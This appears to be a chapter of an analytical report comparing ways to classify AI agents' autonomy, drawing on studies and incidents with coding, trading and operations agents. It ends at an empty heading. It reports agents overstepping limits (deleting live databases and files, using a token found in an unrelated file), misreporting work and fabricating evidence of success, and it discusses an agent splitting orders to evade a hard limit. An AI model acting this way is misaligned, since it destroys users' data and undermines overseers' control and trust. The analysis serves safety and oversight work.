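Nobody publishes a measure of use for coding agents like mileage for vehicles, but logged sessions can serve the same purpose. Two large studies from 2026 show how much such a measure matters. One collected failures that people reported, and the other collected working sessions whether or not anything went wrong.

### Failures that people reported

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) draws on 16,586 GitHub issues, which are public reports that users file. The issues concern 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, which left 789. Al Hasan and two annotators read these and confirmed 547. The study counted unintended harm during ordinary work and excluded attacks.

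They rated 150 of the failures critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 high, meaning severe harm that took extensive manual work to repair. Together that is 326, or nearly 60%. More than 65% of the failures arose while an agent was fixing a bug or setting up and configuring a system. One failure could have several labels, and the most common were:

- breaking an explicit instruction (221)
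- destroying data, code or system files without authorisation (134)
- getting round access controls (100)
- losing track of earlier context (89)
- claiming to have done something without evidence of doing it (86)

Unauthorised destruction and bypassed access controls are, almost by definition, cases where the agent took discretion it was not given. Together they account for between 24% and 43% of the failures, depending on how many failures have both labels.

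Some of the harm was financial and involved no deletion. One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent picked an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without checking the size of the data or the price tiers. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. In terms of the seven decision points, the agent gathered too little information and then chose badly. Requiring the developer to approve each command would have helped only if the approval request had shown the price.

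Al Hasan and Biswas's data can't show that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy", as they claim, because the data include only failures. They concede elsewhere that they can't estimate how often a given task goes wrong. Bug fixing may top the list of failed tasks because developers ask for it most often.

The severity ratings allow a slightly better comparison. About two thirds of the failures in bug fixing and in setup were rated high or critical, compared with fewer than half of those in optimisation and documentation, which Al Hasan and Biswas treat as read-only work. But they have only 64 failures in optimisation and documentation combined, and agents doing these tasks usually change files too.

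They also excluded six agent frameworks because the issues filed there mostly concerned the tools and not the models, so the remaining sample probably understates how much the surrounding software matters. Even so, they attributed six of the 15 failures they examined closely to that software and the other nine to the model.

### Sessions with and without trouble

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Most came from users of SpecStory, a tool that saves chats with agents, who had published the files on GitHub. The rest came from developers who had agreed to share logs of their command-line sessions. About 12,200 sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor, and about 8,300 on the command line, mostly with Claude Code.

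Tang and colleagues looked for misalignment, which they define narrowly as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. GPT-5.4 read each session, extracted such episodes and supported each one with quotations. A second pass discarded nearly half as unsupported, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The episodes fall into seven forms, which can overlap:

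| Form | All episodes | In an editor | On the command line | Share over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% | Rising |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% | No clear trend |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% | Rising |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% | Falling |
| Misdiagnosing the project or system | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% | Falling |
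| Going beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% | Falling |
| Botching a command or tool call | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% | No clear trend |

This sample includes sessions without trouble, so rates can be calculated per session or per user turn (a message from the developer). Al Hasan and Biswas have no comparable count of sessions or turns. Tang and colleagues found about 78 episodes per hundred sessions, and 90.5% of the episodes led only to extra effort and lost trust. In 1,372 episodes, or about 7 per hundred sessions, the agent damaged code, the project or another system. The damage was hard to reverse in 11 of those, or about 5 per 10,000 sessions (95% interval roughly 3 to 10). The real uncertainty is larger, because GPT-5.4's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

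Irreversible harm makes up 27% of the failures in one study and 0.07% of the episodes in the other, a difference of about 400 times. The definitions differ, but Claude Code features heavily in both samples, so most of the gap probably comes from what people choose to report. A developer may well file an issue after losing a month's work, but not after having to repeat an instruction.

The studies also report different trends. Al Hasan and Biswas's monthly count of labelled failures roughly doubled between June and July 2025 and stayed high until the following January. Tang and colleagues found that misalignment per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Both can be right if use grew faster than the rate fell. However, part of the fall may come from a change in the sample, because command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per turn, became more common towards the end.

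Comparing editor and command-line sessions also gives a rough test of whether a higher autonomy level means more incidents. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which developers collaborate closely with an agent in an editor and delegate broader tasks on the command line, so command-line sessions should have more damage if it does. Their percentages work out to about 77 episodes of damage of any kind per thousand editor sessions, but only 52 per thousand command-line sessions. Command-line sessions do have the higher rate of damage to the project as a whole or to outside systems, such as a wrong deployment, at about 20 per thousand compared with 11 in editors.

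Differences in session length, agents and tasks limit how far the second pair of figures supports the case for autonomy levels. Command-line sessions are longer, with a median of five user turns against three, so the difference between the figures would shrink or disappear if measured per turn. The method will also miss damage in the sessions that people supervise least, because a developer who isn't watching can't object.

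That definition also weakens one of the study's main results, that 91% of visible resolutions came only after the developer pushed back. Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer had corrected the agent or objected, so a high figure was almost guaranteed.

Neither study reports whether users had switched off approval, so neither can compare levels with profiles directly.

### When a failing run goes wrong

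Both studies describe what people noticed, which may have happened well after the mistake. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, tried to find the mistake itself. They examined 1,794 runs in which seven models, each in three agent frameworks, attempted 89 command-line tasks from a benchmark. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, they marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Claude drafted the labels, and two people checked every failed run.

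The median failed run had 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the run became unrecoverable around step 12, and the first visible sign of a problem appeared around step 16. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was only one step, so agents usually had less time to recover than the roughly five-step difference between those medians suggests.

In one run, an agent's command to enter a project folder failed without an error message. The agent carried on as if it were in the right place and built an entire website in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder wasn't a repository.

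Zhao and colleagues attribute 31% of the decisive errors to false premises like this one, and another 12% to misreading output, ignoring a warning sign or acting before basic checks. So about 43% of the failures began at two of the seven decision points, gathering information or diagnosing, although the damage appeared later, in what the agent built. This is a point in favour of profiles, because a person asked to approve each command would have seen a series of reasonable-looking commands.

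Accepting the result is also harder than it looks, because the agent may misreport its work. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, and most of this began at or after the point of no return. Misreported work is also common in the other two studies. A reviewer who relies on the agent's summary therefore has little control over the result. Rerunning the tests gives the reviewer more.

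These were benchmark runs in sealed containers, and "failure" meant failing a test, not harming anyone. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed. The timing may differ for current agents and for deletions, which can become irreversible in the same step as the error.

### Four deletions

Individual cases show more of the chain from decision to damage. The four below are all deletions.

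**Replit, 2025.** An agent from Replit, a platform for building and hosting apps, deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. Al Hasan and Biswas, who cite the case as motivation for their study, say the agent had run unauthorised commands. Few instructions are clearer than a code freeze, but the agent evidently still had write access to the live database.

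**PocketOS, April 2026.** PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that on 24 April an agent in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, wrote that the agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and all volume-level backups "in a single API call" to the hosting company, Railway. According to a bubbles.town summary of Crane's report, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It then searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

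Hackread calls the token a root token, while bubbles.town says it had been made for adding and removing web domains. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the customer's AI was "granted a fully permission API token", as quoted in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). These descriptions are compatible about what the token could do, since it could delete live volumes whatever its purpose. The disagreement is over whether the agent was "granted" the token. If the agent found the token in an unrelated file, nobody had given it to the agent for this job, and the discretion to delete the volumes was taken. Cooper's wording makes that discretion sound closer to assigned.

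Cooper also said that the agent had used an older Railway endpoint that lacked the company's "Delayed delete" logic. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper contacting Crane. As the host, Railway could therefore reverse an action that had looked irreversible to PocketOS.

**48,000 files, September 2026.** A developer working on stock options analysis software asked Claude Code to copy some files, then fix and test the copies without touching the originals. The fullest account is InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechRadar's coverage. The first ten of the developer's eleven recovery tasks went well. In the last, the agent had to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were really links to the live files. While cleaning up, it followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files, of which 48,218 were live and some 7,300 were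 due for deletion anyway. The deletion also destroyed the file versions stored in the project's Git repository, so the developer couldn't restore the files from there.

The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. The French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* adds that the agent had written the faulty cleanup script itself. All of this comes from the developer's own Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

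**The Mythic Society, July 2026.** This Indian heritage organisation photographs old inscriptions and temples. Its project director asked Claude Code to clear an application's cache on a Linux system running inside Windows. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* (2026), the agent misplaced quotation marks, which left a variable empty, so a command meant for cache folders deleted everything it could reach, including files on the connected Windows drives. The society lost about 15% of its archival records.

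The agent then noticed the problem and tried to stop the process, but an automated safety check blocked it twice, apparently treating the attempts as interference with the user's work. The deletion ran for about four minutes, until the director shut the system down manually. The blog attributes the damage partly to elevated privileges. That is doubtful, because the command it quotes runs as the web server's own user. The connected Windows drives probably mattered more.

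| Case | Feng and colleagues' level | Where harm entered | Discretion | Access that made it possible | Approval step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | 4 or 5 | Choosing the action | Taken | Write access to the live database | Unclear |
| PocketOS | 4 or 5 | Choosing the action | Taken, on Crane's account | A token that could delete live volumes | None at Railway; unclear in Cursor |
| 48,000 files | 4 | Carrying it out | Assigned, but overstepped by mistake | Links from the test copy to live files | Unclear |
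| Mythic Society | 5 | Carrying it out | Assigned, but overstepped by mistake | Windows drives connected to Linux | Automated check, no person |

These codings are the author's judgement. The levels are the least certain, because Feng and colleagues define them by the user's role, which news reports seldom describe. The decision points are also open to argument. In the PocketOS case, an investigator could blame the diagnosis, since deleting a volume was a strange remedy for a credential mismatch. "Assigned or taken" fits the last two cases badly. Both agents had permission to delete something but deleted far more through a technical mistake. Nobody had given them discretion over the other files, and they hadn't chosen to delete them.

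### The same settings on an ordinary day

A column helps with prediction only if it separates these cases from ordinary sessions with the same tools at the same settings. The autonomy level doesn't, because all four cases are at level 4 or 5 and so is a great deal of uneventful work. According to Anthropic's figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In the review of 290 reports of file damage, users had turned on automatic approval in 28%. If both figures described the same group of users, the relative risk would be less than 1.2. They come from different samples, so this is not an estimate of the true effect.

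The decision point doesn't distinguish these incidents either. They are all deletions, so the harm could hardly have arisen anywhere except in choosing an action or carrying it out. The agent already makes about 80% of the execution decisions in ordinary Claude Code sessions.

Agents also commonly take discretion they were not given. In Tang and colleagues' sample, they broke explicit constraints about 6,200 times, or 30 times per hundred sessions. These violations almost never caused lasting damage.

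The access column looks more promising, partly because the 48,000-file case can be compared with the developer's earlier work. The same developer had used the same tool for ten similar tasks, presumably with the same settings, and nothing went wrong. The eleventh task involved both a folder full of links to live files and a large cleanup, and one case can't show whether the links would have mattered without the cleanup.

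Tang and colleagues' 11 hard-to-reverse episodes also suggest that what an agent can reach affects how bad an incident is. Nine of the 11 (82%) damaged the project as a whole or an outside system, compared with 22% of the episodes with easily reversed damage. In most of the 11, an agent also crossed an explicit authorisation boundary. These episodes don't show that access affects how often incidents happen, and the link to severity is partly built in, because a change to an outside system is usually harder to undo than an edit to a local file.

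### If a person had been asked

People who favour autonomy levels can reasonably argue that requiring a person to approve each action gives that person a chance to stop a disaster. This argument is most convincing for the Replit and PocketOS incidents. Even an inattentive approver might have questioned a request to delete a storage volume, especially from an agent that was supposed to be working in a test environment.

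It is much less convincing for the other two. The Mythic Society's command named a cache folder, and the mistake was in a pair of quotation marks. The cleanup script in the 48,000-file case was meant to delete thousands of files, so a request to run it would have looked right. A report on Cursor's user forum, *[Windows] Agent Shell*, describes a similar error in another tool. A command to remove one temporary folder wiped much of a drive, partly because a backslash before the closing quotation mark changed how Windows read the command. The log recorded about 210,000 deletions in roughly 40 seconds, so a person would have had to spot the error before the command ran. Paid testers caught only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands.

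A lower level of autonomy would probably have prevented some of these incidents, mainly those where the agent chose an action that a person would recognise as wrong. Requiring approval would have done little to prevent incidents where the agent chose a sensible action but made a technical mistake in carrying it out.

### Executing and accepting an irreversible change

A supporter of profiles would describe the problem more narrowly, saying that each agent could carry out a destructive change and, in effect, accept it too, because the change was final before anyone else looked at it. This describes all four cases better than "approval was off" and suggests a different safeguard. The agent can keep its discretion over carrying out the work if deletions go through something like Safin and Balta's write staging before they become permanent. Railway's delayed deletion does roughly this, but the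 PocketOS agent happened to use a route that lacked it.

Irreversible changes that nobody else accepts also seem fairly rare in ordinary use. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the tool calls in its API sample to be irreversible. If the share is similar in coding sessions, this kind of change would distinguish the incidents from ordinary work better than the agent's level of autonomy does.

But a decision profile doesn't record whether a change is irreversible, so the positional explanation works here only with help from the third view.

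The Mythic Society case gives some support for using profiles. The agent had discretion over the deletion but not over stopping it. If the safety check had let it kill the process, it would have had more autonomy and probably done less damage. On a single autonomy scale, that change would count as an increase in risk. A profile would show more discretion over stopping, which a deployer could sensibly allow while restricting deletions. This evidence is one blog's account of one incident, but the point applies more generally. For example, letting pilots abort a take-off without asking anyone gives them more autonomy without making them more dangerous.

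### What the agents could reach

Narrower access would have prevented or reduced the damage in every case, whatever the agent's level or profile, without relying on a person to notice a bad command. Railway's token could have been limited to web domains. The Mythic Society's Linux system could have run without a connection to the Windows drives, although the deletion would still have destroyed the Linux system. Separate user accounts could have protected the live database and the live files.

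However, reviewing incidents after the fact unfairly favors the access view. An agent can't delete what it can't reach, so after any deletion an investigator will find a permission that made it possible. Access is necessary for a deletion, but that doesn't make it a good predictor of one. Millions of developers may keep powerful tokens in forgotten files and never lose a database. Cutting an agent's access to the live system also prevents it from making repairs there.

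Model behaviour also affects the risk. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that an automatic safety system had switched the session to another model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion, and that the switch may have contributed. If so, part of what determined the risk changed during the session, while the user's permissions and the agent's assigned role presumably stayed the same.

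In July, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files in Codex, the company's coding agent. Sottiaux said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access and turned off its sandbox, with no automatic review of its actions. To create a temporary folder, the model would try to redefine the variable that points to the user's home directory, and would delete the home directory by mistake.

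Each view fits part of this explanation. Nothing reviewed the deletion before it happened, the agent could both execute and finalise it, the sandbox was off, and the model was prone to a particular mistake. Because review and the sandbox were both missing, the reports can't show which absence mattered more. OpenAI could find out by counting sessions with each combination of the two settings, including sessions in which nothing went wrong. If, with the sandbox off, deletions were about as common with review as without it, access would be the better predictor. If review prevented most deletions even with the sandbox off, the decision to let the agent act unchecked would matter more.

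## Incidents with trading systems

Investment firms in the European Union already send their regulator a transaction report whenever they buy or sell a financial instrument such as a share, whether or not something went wrong. The report has separate entries for the person or computer algorithm that decided what to trade and the one that decided how to carry out the trade.

### Who chose the trade and who executed it

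The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) defines both entries. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, the choice to buy or sell a specific instrument. Firms fill it in only when they trade for themselves or a client has left the choice to them. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm that chose the trading venue, the firm to send the order to, or any other condition of execution. Each algorithm needs its own permanent code. The Commission requires these identifiers because whoever makes either decision may be responsible for market abuse.

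Suppose a fund manager decides to sell 100,000 shares and leaves the timing to a program. Field 57 names the manager and field 59 names the program. If a program picks the shares and a trader places the orders by hand, field 57 names the program and field 59 names the trader. The two fields correspond roughly to two of the seven decision points, choosing the action and carrying it out.

They can't record an approval, though. If a person and an algorithm both take part in execution, the firm uses its own criteria to name the one it considers primarily responsible. Two firms with the same arrangement could therefore file different reports. Guidance reproduced by Better Regulation also provides a default code, NORE, for when nobody in the firm made the execution decision.

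In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, counts trading as algorithmic if a computer sets any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader must authorise the order before it goes out. Reavis would put such a system at Level 1, but it meets ESMA's definition just as a system that needs no authorisation does. Software that only points out an opportunity doesn't count, provided that execution isn't algorithmic either.

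A companion law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), sets safety rules for algorithmic trading. It separates investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms. It also covers the decisions to stop trading and to change the algorithm, which the trade reports leave out. Its section *Means to ensure resilience* requires a firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, and to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each one. A designated person must also review any material change to a live trading system beforehand. The authority to change the algorithm is close to what Tan calls revision authority.

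The British version of the reporting law still included the two fields in August 2026, but their future in the EU is uncertain. ESMA's *Final Report On RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025) covered revisions to the reporting standard, while ESMA consulted separately on combining it with other reporting regimes. ESMA's *Final Report On the Call for Evidence* (2026) then recommended a single framework in which firms report each transaction once, but did not settle which data points to keep. The next steps depend on legislation still under negotiation, according to *ESMA* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS. LSEG, a financial data company, lists lower priority for less valuable fields as one of the shorter-term measures.

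If the fields are kept, a regulator could use them to calculate incident rates for each combination of person and algorithm. The regulator should measure exposure in orders rather than trades, because an algorithm may split an order into 1,000 small trades where a person would make one. If both had the same error rate per order, the algorithm's rate per trade would be a thousand times lower. The reports cover only completed trades, so they omit orders that a safeguard blocked.

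### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes how Knight's order router failed. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other venues.

The router still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counting function stopped Power Peg once the customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved that function elsewhere in the router and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

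On 1 August the eighth server began sending orders without tracking whether it had sent enough. It produced over 4 million executions from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million.

People had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff didn't usually read such messages. At the opening, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router. While the router was still trading, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

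Until the attempted repair, all eight servers did the same job for the same firm, with the same access to the market and the same lack of human approval. Seven of them worked, and no autonomy level or decision profile could have picked out the eighth, because the difference was in the code. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a case where the model's behaviour mattered more than its assignment.

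A profile helps describe the failure. The router could decide when to stop, and the part that made this decision was broken. People could also stop it, but they didn't know what was wrong or when they were supposed to disconnect it.

### The May 2010 crash

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited summary of the official report on the crash of 6 May 2010 by the SEC and the derivatives regulator, the CFTC. US share prices were already falling that day on news of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or how fast it sold.

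This rule is flawed because heavy trading doesn't always mean there are many willing buyers. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, the algorithm sells 2,700, although no new buyer has appeared. Something like this happened on 6 May, when the algorithm sold faster as volume rose. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

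The E-Mini fell more than 5% in under five minutes. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. The algorithm went on selling until about 2:51. In the wider share market, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, some for as little as a penny. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

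It is debatable how much of this the algorithm caused. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, while long-term sellers as a group had sold over 80,000 more than they bought.

The same fund company had made a similarly large sale within the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. The difference can't be attributed to human involvement alone, because the criterion and the state of the market also changed. An algorithm with a minimum price would have had the same discretion score for carrying out the trade, a 2, but might have stopped selling by itself. A decision profile doesn't record the criterion, which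 was probably the most important fact about this decision.

### Citigroup, 2022

In the third case, a person made the mistake. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of their value, creating a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

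The trader checked one field, which should have shown the basket's value. Because a data feed was down, the software multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of by the index price, so the field showed −58,000,000, roughly the figure the trader expected. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. A final box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

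The automatic controls did much better:

| What happened to the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader entered them | $444 billion |
| Blocks that the trader couldn't override cancelled some | $248 billion |
| Missing data or closed markets kept some out | $7 billion |
| The execution algorithm received the rest | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended some during trading | $163 billion |
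| Exchanges executed sales before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Hard blocks and automatic suspensions caught orders worth $411 billion, about 93% of the total, though many of the suspended orders had already partly executed. The algorithm also spread its sales over the day, which gave the trader time to notice. The trader saw the wrong position on a risk screen at 09:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10, about 14 minutes after trading began. Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares briefly fell just over 4%.

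The people assigned to monitor the algorithm didn't stop it. The usual team had handed monitoring over to another desk that morning, and that desk didn't pass on any of the 284 alerts about oversized orders. While European markets fell, its staff phoned people around the firm and read newswires to find out why. A second team sent an email about the orders 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled them.

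Citigroup could have prevented the incident with a hard limit on the value of a whole basket. Its New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had only a $2 billion limit on each order within the basket.

### Which decision the cases have in common

| Case | Feng and colleagues' level | Where harm entered | Discretion | Access that made it possible | Approval step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
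| Knight Capital | 5 | Stopping | Assigned, but overstepped through a fault | No firm-wide cap on orders | None for the router's orders |
| May 2010 | 5 | Setting the goal and limits | Assigned | Could sell $4.1 billion of futures at any price | A person chose the algorithm, not each order |
| Citigroup | 4 | Choosing the action, by a person | Assigned | No hard limit on the whole basket | A person overrode the warnings |

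Assigning levels to these systems again takes judgement, because Feng and colleagues designed the levels for AI agents. Citigroup's system is at level 4 because the trader confirmed the basket before the algorithm took over.

In these three cases, Knight's customers, the fund company and the Citigroup trader decided what to buy or sell. No algorithm had investment discretion, so such discretion can't have caused the incidents, but three cases can't show that giving it to an algorithm is safe.

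An algorithm had discretion over execution in every one of these incidents, but that is usually the case in trading. ESMA describes professional trading without algorithms as now an exception. Knight's router alone handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares, mostly without incident.

Control over stopping may be a better explanation, at least for the size of the loss. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. If the loss had built up evenly, a halt after five minutes would have kept it to around $50 million. In the other two cases, automatic controls did much of the stopping. Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

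Like the Mythic Society's deletion, this supports profiles over a single scale. But how quickly people can stop the system, and whether they know they should, matter more than who may stop it. People could stop trading at both Knight and Citigroup, so a profile would show the same entry for both. Slow stopping also looks important partly because of how cases become public, since an error that a firm halts within seconds costs little and rarely leads to a regulator's report. The Knight case was the first enforcement action under the US market access rule, according to the SEC (2013), and 11KBW (2024) describes Citigroup's £33.88 million fine from Britain's banking supervisor as the first under the supervisor's algorithmic trading rules.

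An autonomy level would have ranked Knight above Citigroup, and Knight did lose nearly ten times as much. The ranking is right mostly by luck. Citigroup lost less because of hard blocks, suspensions and an algorithm that sold slowly, not because a person had approved the basket. If users of the composite risk score for banks had counted the trader's confirmation as approval of every action, they would have badly misrated Citigroup's arrangement, placing it in the lowest-risk tier.

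### From fixed rules to AI agents

The algorithms in these cases followed fixed rules, so they could not look for a way round a safeguard, as an AI agent might. If Citigroup's limit rejected an order for $3 billion, an agent trying to complete the sale could split it into two orders of $1.5 billion each, and both would pass. The lesson about hard limits still applies, but a limit on the total is more important for an agent than for a conventional algorithm, and the agent must not be able to change it.

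An AI agent could make the same mistake as the Citigroup trader. It would enter the order through a software tool, and putting a number in the wrong field is an ordinary tool-calling error. The agent would then have made the mistake while carrying out the order. A person might catch it, or might click through the warnings, as the trader did with 711 of them.

Identifying and testing an AI agent would be harder. The EU rules require a separate identification code for each set of software code or trading strategy, which works well when the software determines what the algorithm does. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, what it reads and a model that another company may update. ESMA's briefing (2026) recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component or replace an outside provider. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material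 change that nobody has tested. The briefing cites the extended use of AI in algorithmic trading as a reason for covering it.

Trading also requires a narrower definition of an incident, because if any loss counted, every unprofitable trade would be one. A bad trade loses money even though the agent did what it was assigned to do. Language models can lose a lot of real money this way in live contests such as Alpha Arena. A mistaken trade is one that nobody intended, such as most of Knight's 4 million executions, and it is an incident even if it makes money. An unauthorised trade is one that the agent chose to make outside its mandate. The sale in May 2010 was intended and authorised, so for the fund company it was at worst a badly executed trade, although it contributed to harm for other people.

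The distinction matters most for an agent that holds the keys to its own cryptocurrency wallet. If its owner allows it to trade two currencies and it loses half the money on a poor forecast, the loss comes from its choice of action, a risk the owner had accepted. If it misplaces a decimal point and buys ten times too much, the harm comes from how it carries out the trade. If a stranger's message persuades it to send the money away, it has taken discretion that nobody gave it. The owner would see a similar balance in all three cases, so a list of losses alone couldn't show which was the better guide, the agent's level of autonomy or where in the workflow it held discretion.

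Records of such trades may also be incomplete. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Identification of a person or computer algorithm* (2025) extends the execution entry to companies that provide cryptocurrency services, but an agent trading directly from its own wallet may not use such a company. The exchanges reversed mistaken trades in May 2010, but an agent trading this way may have nobody to do that. A wallet that can trade but can't send money elsewhere would prevent the theft but not the other two losses. Keeping only a small balance in the wallet would limit all three.

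## Incidents with operations agents

Operations agents keep computer systems running by deploying software, changing settings, responding to alarms and managing storage. A coding agent can do useful work without access to live data, but an agent that repairs outages usually has to change live systems. Its makers therefore have to choose where in the repair a person gives approval.

### From an alarm to a fix

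Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells an agent called AWS Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent. In an example from AWS, a rise in server errors sets off an alarm, and the agent starts testing possible causes. Within about four minutes, it finds that newly deployed code is writing to a database faster than the database allows. It posts the diagnosis to the team's chat and suggests adding capacity or undoing the deployment. If the customer puts Microsoft's equivalent, Azure SRE Agent, in autonomous mode, it can also make the repair without asking for approval.

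The decision profiles of the two agents are as follows:

| Decision point | Typical choice during an outage | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent, autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal and limits | Which alarms to handle, what the agent may touch | 0 | 0 |
| Gathering information | Which logs, measurements and recent changes to read | 2 | 2 |
| Diagnosing | Faulty release, overload, wrong setting | 2 | 2 |
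| Choosing the action | Restart, add capacity, undo the release | 1 | 2 |
| Carrying it out | Which command to run, on which resource | 1 | 2 |
| Accepting the result | Whether the service has recovered | 2 | 2 |
| Stopping or handing back | Try another fix, undo, call an engineer | 1 | 2 |

For each change, AWS has the agent propose the exact operation, its target and the steps to undo it, so one approval covers both choosing the action and carrying it out. Afterwards the agent checks on its own whether the problem is gone. The last entry for AWS is a 1 because every further change needs another approval.

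The Azure agent has at least as much discretion as the AWS agent at every stage and more in at least one, so a single level would rank the two products correctly. Microsoft labels its setting "Agent autonomy level". Both agents get freedom to investigate before they get freedom to act, whereas the 3GPP levels for mobile networks start with execution. A single scale could therefore work well for cloud repairs or for mobile networks, but probably not for both.

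### Where the products ask for approval

In review mode, Azure's other main setting, the agent asks before it changes anything in the customer's cloud systems, but not before it reads data there. Microsoft says the agent also doesn't ask before sending an email or posting to a chat, unless the company adds its own checks. By default, then, it needs approval to restart a server but not to email customers that their data is safe, even though that email would be hard to take back. AWS has different rules for its FinOps Agent, which analyses cloud costs. According to AWS's *Agent guardrail controls*, posting a chat message counts as a write action, and whether it needs approval depends on the action and how it started.

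Microsoft recommends review mode for outages in production (the live systems that customers use), but new incident response plans start in autonomous mode. A company that keeps the default therefore has less human approval of the agent's actions than Microsoft advises. Permissions can make up for some of this, because an agent in autonomous mode that lacks permission for a change has to ask a person for temporary access. A company can create an approval step by withholding a permission, and the autonomy setting doesn't show that step.

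AWS's agent was read-only until 25 August 2026, when AWS also let it make changes. Takayama (2026) tested the new feature in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. The role that AWS supplies sets the most the agent can be allowed to do, which is almost everything except managing accounts and identities. When an operator approves a change, the agent receives temporary credentials for only that operation on that resource. This addresses the earlier problem in which a user authorised one email to Alice, but the agent could also write to Bob. In Takayama's first test, AWS blocked the proposed firewall change because it wasn't on its list of supported actions. In the second, Takayama approved a new network route, and the service recovered.

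The agent won't perform some operations even if an operator approves them. It won't delete databases, storage or servers, because AWS wants people to do that with their own credentials. It also won't change the boundaries that limit its own permissions. The entry in the table's profile is therefore too high for these operations and should be 0.

AWS also describes a design in which a finished repair plan triggers a second agent, Kiro, to fix the underlying code. Whoever builds such a chain has to decide separately where a person approves Kiro's work.

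### The Kiro outage

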